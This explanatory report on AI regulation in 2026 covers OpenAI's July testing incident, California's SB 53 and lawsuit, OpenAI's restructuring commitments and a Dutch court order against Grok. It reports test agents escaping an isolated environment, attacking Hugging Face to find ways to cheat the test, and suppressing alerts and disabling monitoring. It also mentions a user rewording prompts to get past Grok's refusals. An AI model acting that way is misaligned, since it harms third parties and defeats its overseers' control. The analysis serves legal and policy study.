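In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. AI agents running on the models escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that about 700 agents allegedly took part. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

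OpenAI says it learned of the escape only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI had run the test without some of the safeguards that stop its released models from hacking. Testers have a good reason to leave safeguards out, because a model that refuses to hack reveals little about how well it could. But the testers then depend on the isolated environment and their own monitoring to prevent harm. In July, the agents got out of the environment, and the monitoring didn't alert OpenAI in time.

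SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them depend on serious harm having occurred.

| Kind of incident | What the definition requires | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) | Unauthorised access that results in death or bodily injury | No reported deaths or injuries |
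| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Harm from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An autonomous cyberattack, but no reported harm near that scale |
| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury | The agents escaped OpenAI's control, but nobody reported an injury |
| Deception of the developer | A model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

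The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. This claim is convincing for the first three kinds of incident but less clear for the fourth, because the fourth doesn't require anyone to have been hurt.

An incident of the fourth kind has to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's evaluation prompted the models to hack, which is not necessarily the same as testing whether they would deceive OpenAI. If the agents used deception to get past OpenAI's monitoring and escape, the state could argue that the incident was reportable, but it would also have to show that the escape demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could answer that the agents exploited a technical flaw without deceiving anyone. The public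 can't tell whether the company filed a confidential report anyway.

The gap was partly deliberate. The Assembly committee's list of concessions includes limiting some categories of incident to those that result in harm. This spares developers from reporting minor events but excludes near misses, which a regulator can learn from before anyone gets hurt. For example, an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks a company could later attack a hospital.

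Other parts of SB 53 still applied to the testing. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally, and the developer must follow that framework. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that, after the attack, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use. The models in the July test were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour doesn't settle the earlier dispute. But their agents kept up an attack for more than two days, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that these models lacked long-range autonomy.

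### OpenAI's request to extend the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

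OpenAI's definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not agents that compromised only OpenAI's own systems, as the state alleges some did. The proposed cybersecurity rules might have reduced the risk of such internal compromises.

By August 2026, OpenAI was asking for duties during training, which was a change of position. In 2024, it had opposed SB 1047, a bill that covered the training stage and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to Future of Privacy Forum, SB 1047 would have required developers to put safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability in place before they began training a model. OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53 in 2025.

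*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a possible commercial motive for the request. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argued that expensive monitoring rules could protect OpenAI from newer competitors that can't afford them, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. His concern is weaker while the act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because a start-up training smaller models would have no new duties.

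The Next Web reported that the request came in the final days of the legislative session and that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Neither Newsom's office nor a spokesperson for Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, responded to Politico. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models in training if the amendments failed. An amendment would normally apply only to later conduct, so even a quick change would not have made the July attack a reportable incident.

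### From disclosure to subpoena

Other states acted before California announced a formal investigation. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve 11 categories of records, including any about earlier break-ins and staff warnings. They also asked it to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely.

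The letter was not a court order, so OpenAI had no immediate duty to stop the tests. Stopping them could also have created a different safety problem, because a developer needs some way to find out whether a new model is capable of dangerous hacking before releasing it. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it assesses such capabilities. The request to preserve records had more legal force, since a court can punish a company for destroying evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit.

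California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. His office said in a press release that it had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, apparently around 1 October. The subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks.

The state alleges that OpenAI did not properly comply with a subpoena, which is itself a binding obligation. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that OpenAI allegedly handed over redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders and only general descriptions of selected incidents. The state says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

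The accusation is serious but untested. About six and a half weeks passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit, and companies often negotiate over the scope of a large request. When a company won't answer a subpoena, a state can normally ask a judge to order it to comply, and the judge decides whether the request was reasonable. No published account of the lawsuit mentions such an order. OpenAI says it engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

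The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI must therefore have given the investigators some substantive information, even if it withheld the details they wanted.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count the same as one that broke into a company. It is also unclear how many tests OpenAI ran, so nobody outside the company can say whether 80 losses of control is a high or low rate.

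### The complaint of 16 November

Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The suit makes two legal claims and names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and OpenAI Group PBC, its for-profit arm.

The consumer-protection claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources.

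Whether OpenAI's staff noticed that agents had escaped could matter at trial. If they noticed and continued the tests, the company's public assurances would look knowingly false. If they never noticed, the state would have a stronger argument that the monitoring was poor than that the company lied about it. The state might win either way, because a practice can be unfair without being fraudulent, but it would need different evidence.

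The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people, such as a polluted river or a blocked road. California argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who relies on a connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such testing. It also argues that OpenAI disrupted organisations and services in the state, and so interfered with Californians' use of their property.

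The state cites other incidents to show that the Hugging Face incident was not isolated. They include access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June, attacks on databases of widely used software code, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents allegedly obtained administrator-level access. The Associated Press reports that the complaint also relies on OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

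These examples support the claim that the risk is continuing, which matters when a state asks a court to control future conduct. They are weaker evidence of harm to Californians, since some of the affected systems belonged to foreign governments. The state may need to prove more about local effects or persuade the judge that a risk to the internet in general is enough.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants the company to return profits from the alleged misconduct and any money or property it acquired through unfair competition. It is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

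Of these remedies, the injunction could have the greatest practical effect. If it set specific monitoring requirements, the court could hold OpenAI in contempt for later failing to meet them, and the state would no longer have to prove that poor monitoring was unfair or a nuisance. A general order to test models "safely" would be much harder to enforce, because the two sides would have to argue about what "safely" meant.

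### Whether the lawsuit relies on SB 53

SB 53 doesn't appear to be a separate basis for the suit. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but neither the title page nor the introduction cites SB 53. The main news reports on the lawsuit also describe only the claims under those two older laws.

SB 53 could still matter indirectly. A plaintiff can normally show that a business practice was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law by proving that it broke another statute. A later passage of the complaint could cite SB 53 for that purpose, and the title page and news reports do not rule this out. The introduction alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which closely resembles the breach of a framework that SB 53 penalises.

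The state may have preferred the older laws for several reasons. Under them, it doesn't have to show that the July attack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, connect every allegation to a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, or win an argument about what OpenAI's framework meant. It can also ask for an injunction and the return of profits, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties. Bonta's office has not publicly explained its choice and may have had other reasons.

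The choice doesn't prevent a later claim under SB 53. Under the act, its duties add to those in other laws and don't limit existing remedies. Bonta also has separate authority over OpenAI through the October 2025 restructuring agreement, under which the company's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release.

If the state wins without relying on SB 53, the result will provide little evidence about whether the act works. It would show that a general law against unfair business practices can be applied to dangerous testing after an attack. SB 53 would have contributed only if the documents it required OpenAI to write helped prove the case, for example by showing that the company had promised safeguards it didn't use.

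### OpenAI's answer and the case since

OpenAI's main public response is that the state has singled it out. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI had since the attack made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned behaviour. Its measures include stronger safeguards and a framework, published on 16 September, for deciding when to disclose such incidents.

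This answer has some support. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, so the problem is wider than one company. But another company's failure doesn't make OpenAI's assurances about its own testing true. If every major lab knew that its agents could escape, the argument might help the state, which says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI has called it unprecedented.

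OpenAI's new safeguards are relevant to what the court should order. If the company can show that it has already fixed its testing environment, it can argue that an injunction is unnecessary. The state will probably respond that incidents are continuing and that OpenAI can withdraw a voluntary measure at any time. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest significantly more in intervening quickly when models misbehave.

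The case is at an early stage, and no court is known to have ruled on the state's allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November, defending the suit and writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety". Several other attorneys general have said they are investigating breaches linked to OpenAI's models. None of their states has SB 53, so they too would have to rely on other laws, such as those on consumer protection and data privacy.

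## OpenAI's restructuring agreement with two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, so that he would not oppose its corporate restructuring. The agreement was already in place when Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026. A company can change its safety framework under SB 53 at any time, but OpenAI can end this agreement only with the attorney general's written consent. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained similar commitments.

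### Why the attorneys general had power over OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, benefits all of humanity. A charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose. State attorneys general are responsible for checking this, because the people a charity is meant to benefit are usually too scattered to do it themselves.

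California's attorney general is primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in the state. The memorandum of understanding published by the California Attorney General's Office (2025) cites this power as its basis. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

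*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as OpenAI, describing their purpose as benefiting humanity. But such a promise doesn't turn a company's property into charitable assets. The attorneys general had authority over OpenAI because a charity controlled it.

Jennings opened her review in October 2024, when OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI changed the plan in 2025 so that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. Special shares give the Foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's ordinary stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion when the deal closed.

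Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring. The California memorandum is dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced her decision the next day. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritises safety and uses charitable assets for their intended purpose.

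### What the safety clauses require

Under clause 8 of the California memorandum, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh its mission alongside other interests, but under this rule they may not use stockholders' financial interests to justify taking a risk.

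If another month of testing would cost the company $200 million in sales, the directors couldn't skip it to spare stockholders that loss. But they might argue that the mission needs the money, because research on safe AI is expensive. Clause 8 doesn't clearly exclude this argument, and OpenAI describes its structure as one in which the mission and commercial success advance together.

Clause 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee inside the nonprofit. The nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee oversees both how OpenAI develops models and how it releases them.

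Clause 11 confirms that the committee can order measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within the risk thresholds that would otherwise permit release. This goes further than SB 53, which lets nobody impose requirements beyond those in a developer's own framework. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

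Under clause 10, the committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive all the information that the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. Zico Kolter, who already chaired the committee, kept the post. When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit's other seven directors also served on the company's board.

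Clause 13 requires the company to give the nonprofit, without charge, the staff, technology and other resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

Clause 14 gave OpenAI one year to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Clause 17 requires the company to publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission. Under clause 18, members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior members of the company must be available every quarter.

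### The public evidence on each clause

The table compares these duties with what was publicly known in early December 2026.

| Clause | Deadline | Public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8: only the mission counts on safety | Continuous | The rule is in the company's charter; directors' reasons are not public | Met on paper; cannot be told in practice |
| 9: approval right for the committee | Contract due as part of the restructuring | The committee remains in the nonprofit; the contract is not public | Cannot be told |
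| 10: separate chair | From the restructuring | Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board; what information he receives is not public | Met for the seat; cannot be told for the information |
| 11: power to halt releases | Continuous | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delays | Met |
| 13: resources for the nonprofit | Continuous | No known staff for overseeing the company by September 2026 | Cannot be told |
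| 14: second nonprofit-only director | 28 October 2026 | The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026 | Met |
| 17: annual public report | 28 October 2026, if the year runs from the restructuring | No known report | Cannot be told; probably missed |
| 18: regular meetings | Twice a year and quarterly | Nothing about the meetings is public | Cannot be told |

### The committee's record

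The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes Kolter as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

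Kolter was in a position to know about the delays, and he would have taken a risk by inventing facts that company records could contradict. But he was describing his own committee's work, and the quoted testimony doesn't include the models, dates or reasons. The committee's current authority dates from September 2024, so one or both delays may have happened before OpenAI signed the memorandum.

He also spoke of requesting delays, whereas clause 11 lets the committee require them. The company's cooperation may mean that everyone accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily tolerate. Delaying a release that the company badly wanted to go ahead would be a harder test, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether either of the two delays involved such a release.

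Much less is known about the committee's role in testing. The Hugging Face attack began with models under evaluation, so the power to halt releases would not have been enough to prevent it. The committee's wider oversight of model development could have helped if the committee knew of the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, but Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone told the committee about earlier escapes.

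### Not For Private Gain's assessment

Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI named the second nonprofit-only director. The assessment's five signatories, who work for the advocacy group Encode and for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, called the restructuring "a major loss for the public". In Not For Private Gain's earlier *November update*, they had concluded that the outcome contradicted OpenAI's charitable mission but was a substantial improvement on the original plan.

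The September assessment covers 20 commitments, including some that have little to do with safety, such as keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California.

| Assessment | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 |
| Too early to determine | 2 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |

The coalition confirmed no outright breach, though it had every reason to look for one. But it confirmed full compliance with only a quarter of the commitments. "Presumed compliant" mostly means that there was no public sign of a problem, and OpenAI could neglect several of these duties without the public being able to tell.

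One of the three potential breaches concerns clause 8. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to an evaluation on 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, but advised that they did not have to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

These decisions look poor in hindsight, but they are weak evidence of a breach of clause 8. The clause restricts what directors may consider, and no public evidence shows that directors made these decisions or knew about them. Even if they did, a director can misjudge a risk while thinking only of the mission. To prove a breach, the attorney general would need board minutes, messages or testimony showing that the directors considered profits.

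The coalition's concern about clause 13 is better founded. At the trial, Kolter confirmed that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. By September, OpenAI had announced no staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the nonprofit had no chief executive. The members of the Safety and Security Committee are part-time directors, and they would struggle to check a large AI developer's work without help.

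Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was also asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took his answer as a sign that OpenAI overlooks the nonprofit's duty to supervise. The answer may not show that, because the question was about research staff, and a committee can supervise safety work without employing the people who do it.

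A staff shortage would not necessarily breach clause 13, because the company only has to provide what the nonprofit reasonably requires, which may be little if the nonprofit asks for little. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who would have to request more resources also oversee the company that would have to provide them.

The third potential breach concerns clause 15, which requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but according to the coalition, six of the ten people then on the nonprofit's board had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum lets the company's board decide whether a relationship could compromise a director's judgement, so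 OpenAI itself determines whether it satisfies the clause.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI says the overlap between the boards is deliberate, meant to advance the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success together and to avoid "fragmented governance". Two boards with different members could disagree for months about an urgent decision. But the agreement gives the nonprofit power over the company on safety so that the nonprofit can disagree with it.

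Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made several changes after talking to the attorneys general and was better for it. The OpenAI Foundation also credited them with helping to strengthen its governance. These statements would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue later that the commitments were unreasonable.

### The second director

On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano would join the nonprofit's board and the Safety and Security Committee. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models.

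According to the Foundation's own announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, as Kolter is. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) instead reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, in which case he would not have satisfied clause 14. *OpenAI Report Card*, a highly critical review published around the agreement's first anniversary, accepted that his appointment met the requirement, though "just barely".

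The wording of the California memorandum leaves some doubt about whether OpenAI complied. Clause 14 refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), and Christiano was not a director when the parties signed. Read strictly, the clause required OpenAI to move an existing director off the company's board. OpenAI seems to have expected to do this, because it had promised that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only the nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice, however, describes the same commitment without the word "current", as a duty to have at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board.

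Moving an existing director would have left eight people serving on both boards, while appointing a new one left nine. Still, "current" could mean someone who is a director at the deadline, and no attorney general is known to have objected. A newcomer who knows the technical problems may also be a better check on the company than a director who has helped run it for the past year.

Not everyone expects Christiano to be independent. In a reply to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a critic who had also been affiliated with OpenAI argued that Christiano was in effect committing himself not to discuss AI companies honestly by joining. Directors have to keep many things confidential, so the public may well hear less from him. But whether he challenges the company in private matters more for clause 14, and outsiders cannot observe that.

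### The annual report

OpenAI had released no known annual report under clause 17 by early December 2026, five weeks after the restructuring's first anniversary. Not For Private Gain had found none in September either. OpenAI is unlikely to have published one unnoticed, because the clause calls for "fully public" reports and critics had been waiting for the first.

OpenAI could argue that it isn't late. Clause 17 requires reports "at least annually" but doesn't specify when the first year begins. If the year runs from the restructuring, as Not For Private Gain assumed, the report was due in late October. If the duty follows calendar years, OpenAI might have until the end of December 2026 or later. Clause 14 sets its deadline at one year from the restructuring, which suggests that the parties could have written an equally precise deadline into Clause 17 if they had wanted one.

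The clause also gives little guidance on content. A report full of research achievements and charitable grants could arguably demonstrate progress toward the mission without mentioning the Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain therefore listed eight topics for OpenAI to cover, including when the committee has required a delay or a safeguard, what resources it has, and how it learned of safety incidents.

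The list also included the "stop-and-assist" commitment in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that clause 4 requires the company to publish. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, so the company has complied with clause 4. The coalition wanted the report to confirm that OpenAI still stands by the promise and to explain how the company would carry it out.

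### What outsiders cannot verify

The contract behind clause 9 is the most important missing document, because "effective approval right" could mean two different things. The company might need the committee's agreement before it tests a dangerous model, or it might only have to inform the committee and wait for an objection. If the committee did not respond, the test would be blocked under the first arrangement but could go ahead under the second. A busy committee of part-time directors would therefore be a much stronger safeguard under the first.

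OpenAI has also not explained publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. A model's release clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a military contract or a change to the company's monitoring software does. Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and called for publication of the nonprofit's September 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority.

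Bonta's office can check more than the public can. OpenAI must promptly give the office the contract and any material amendments, and must supply timely information about its operations before the regular meetings. The office could therefore know whether OpenAI is complying with clauses 9 and 18. But clause 18 only requires OpenAI's representatives to be available, so if no meeting took place, the attorney general's staff may never have asked for one.

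It is also uncertain how these arrangements would work if OpenAI sold shares on the stock market, which its finance chief has told employees will happen in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation keeps control only while it holds its special shares, which its board may decide to give up. Under clause 19, the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to a material reduction in the rights of those shares. It must also pay for experts to help the office review the proposal, but the clause doesn't expressly give the attorney general a veto.

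### Enforcing the memorandum

The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking it. Under clause 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted. The attorney general could ask that court to order OpenAI to keep its promises. If OpenAI disobeyed the order, the court could find it in contempt. A first breach might therefore lead to little more than legal fees and some embarrassment for OpenAI.

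The attorneys general had more leverage before the restructuring closed, when they could still object to it. By March 2026, OpenAI had raised another $122 billion from investors at a valuation of $852 billion. Trying to undo the restructuring would now affect all those investors, so a threat to do it over a late report would not be credible. But Bonta reserved all his rights in the memorandum, and he still supervises the nonprofit's charitable assets, which gives him other grounds for action if a breach is serious enough.

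No case under clause 24 is publicly known. Bonta's November lawsuit relies on general state laws, so it doesn't directly test the memorandum. If the annual report never appears, clause 17 would be the easiest clause to enforce, because a judge could set a deadline and anyone could see whether OpenAI had met it. It would be much harder to check whether OpenAI had obeyed an order to consider only the mission.

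## Court orders to AI companies: Grok in Amsterdam and three US orders

Even when a court order carries a daily penalty, somebody has to show that the company disobeyed it. On 26 March 2026, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from undressing residents of the Netherlands without their consent. It also forbade xAI to produce child sexual abuse material there. More than eight months later, the public doesn't know whether xAI has obeyed.

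### The parties and the images

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, brought the case with support from a victims' fund. Dutch law let it sue on behalf of the people it represents, so no victim had to come forward. The defendants in Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) are xAI, which runs Grok; X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), based in Dublin, which runs the social network X in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom; and X Corp., which runs X elsewhere.

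In late December 2025, Musk announced that users could edit images on X with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the next 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The nonprofit extrapolated from a sample, and a sexualised image isn't necessarily illegal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) therefore overstates the estimate by reporting "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But even if the true total were a tenth of the estimate, Grok would have made about 27,000 sexualised images a day.

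| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X launches image editing with Grok |
| 4 January 2026 | xAI strengthens its filters against sexualised images of children, according to its lawyers |
| 9 January | Grok's image generation becomes available only to paying users |
| 14 January | X announces measures to stop the Grok account on X from putting real people in revealing clothing |
| 16 January | The Guardian reports that it could still make and post videos of real women stripping to bikinis |
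| 20 January | xAI has worldwide restrictions on revealing images of real people in place, according to its lawyers |
| 4 February | Offlimits demands that the companies stop |
| 24 February | Offlimits serves the summonses |
| 9 March | Offlimits tests Grok again |
| 12 March | The court hears the case |
| 26 March | The court issues its order |

### Why the judge doubted the safeguards

The companies agreed that Grok should not make either kind of image but disputed the need for a court order to prevent it. In a 6 March letter, their lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still permitted such images.

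On 9 March, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and obtained a video that placed him in a sexualised context. Grok did not check whether he had consented. Offlimits also obtained images of a fictional girl, whom it described as about 14. One image was clearly sexualised but not explicitly nude, and the judge left open whether it was illegal.

The companies' own arguments also counted against them. They claimed that Grok could no longer make child sexual abuse material but also argued that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. NL Times' *Impossible to 100% prevent abuse, Grok lawyers say in Dutch case* reports that their lawyers made the second argument at the hearing. The judge also noticed that the January measures covered Grok on X and its website, but apparently not the standalone app.

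The companies had repeated Offlimits' prompts on X, and Grok refused them. The judge thought this was not enough, partly because the companies admitted that they had not tested prompts mentioning a child's age. They explained that such tests are prohibited, which is a good reason not to run them. But without the tests, they had little basis for calling the output impossible.

The judge emphasised that Grok had made the video on the same day the companies denied it could, but the judgment's statement of facts dates the denial three days earlier. The discrepancy doesn't help the companies much, because they maintained the denial at the hearing, after Offlimits had sent them its examples.

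xAI also argued that users make the images and merely use Grok as a tool. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them. An injunction looks to future conduct, so the judge did not have to decide who should pay for past harm.

xAI has since tried to hold a user responsible in the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that the company sued a South Carolina man in July for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. According to PCWPlus' *Beperelte egyik felhasználóját az xAI a Grokkal készített deepfake-ek miatt*, xAI alleges that he reworded his requests after Grok refused them, and that he misused the service until 18 February 2026. If any reworded request succeeded after 20 January, xAI's own lawsuit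 would be evidence that the safeguards it described in Amsterdam had a gap.

### What each company must do

The judge based the ban on undressing people in photographs on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because Grok processes a real person's data when it alters their photograph. Images of fictional children may involve nobody's data, so the judge based the ban covering them on Dutch tort law.

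| Company | What the order forbids |
|---|---|
| xAI | Making or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent; making, distributing, offering, displaying or possessing child pornography in the Netherlands |
| X Corp. | Offering Grok on X while Grok breaks the ban on undressing |
| XIUC | Offering Grok on X while Grok breaks either ban |

X Corp.'s duty is narrower because the judge found no jurisdiction over images of fictional people distributed outside the Netherlands. Each company must also confirm to Offlimits in writing how it has complied. A company that breaks any of its duties owes Offlimits €100,000 for each day or part of a day, up to €10 million.

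Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that the companies had ten working days to send the confirmation, but the English translation of the judgment contains no such deadline. Without one, Offlimits and the companies could disagree about when a failure to send the confirmation became a breach.

The two sides could also disagree about where the ruling applies. Metronieuws' *Rechter verbiedt uitkleedfunctie in chatbot Grok* (2026) reported that the judge had refused a worldwide ban, while Offlimits (2026) announced that the ruling "applies worldwide". The ban on undressing protects only people who live in the Netherlands, so an image of someone who lives in Brazil would not breach it. But xAI can't comply just by blocking Dutch users, because a user in Belgium could upload a photograph of a colleague who lives in the Netherlands. Grok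 doesn't check where the people in photographs live, so the safest way to comply is to remove the function everywhere.

### A faster route than the regulators

The court ruled 87 days after X launched the feature and 30 days after Offlimits served its summonses. Jahangir reports that Offlimits sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly given the harm.

The European Commission opened an investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on 3 December, more than ten months later. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened its own investigation in February, and the British regulator Ofcom opened another under the Online Safety Act.

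The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, because the Amsterdam judge had to decide only whether Offlimits' claims were plausible and urgent enough for an interim order. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok across the EU, and it has to let the company answer the evidence. But the Digital Services Act also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, and it is not known to have done so over Grok.

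The Commission's wider investigation could address a problem that the Dutch order does not. X must publish yearly assessments of its service's risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X in effect decided for itself that Grok was outside the assessment, much as New York employers decide whether their hiring tools are covered. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system the reports should have included. If the Commission agrees, its decision would affect other platforms that add chatbots.

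### What followed the order

Offlimits director Robbert Hoving was "100 percent certain" that the companies would appeal, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Verbod op uitkleedfunctie Grok is baanbrekend, zegt Offlimits*. No appeal is publicly known. The Dutch Code of Civil Procedure allows four weeks to appeal an interim judgment, so the companies had until about 23 April. An appeal would not have automatically suspended the order, because the judge made it immediately enforceable.

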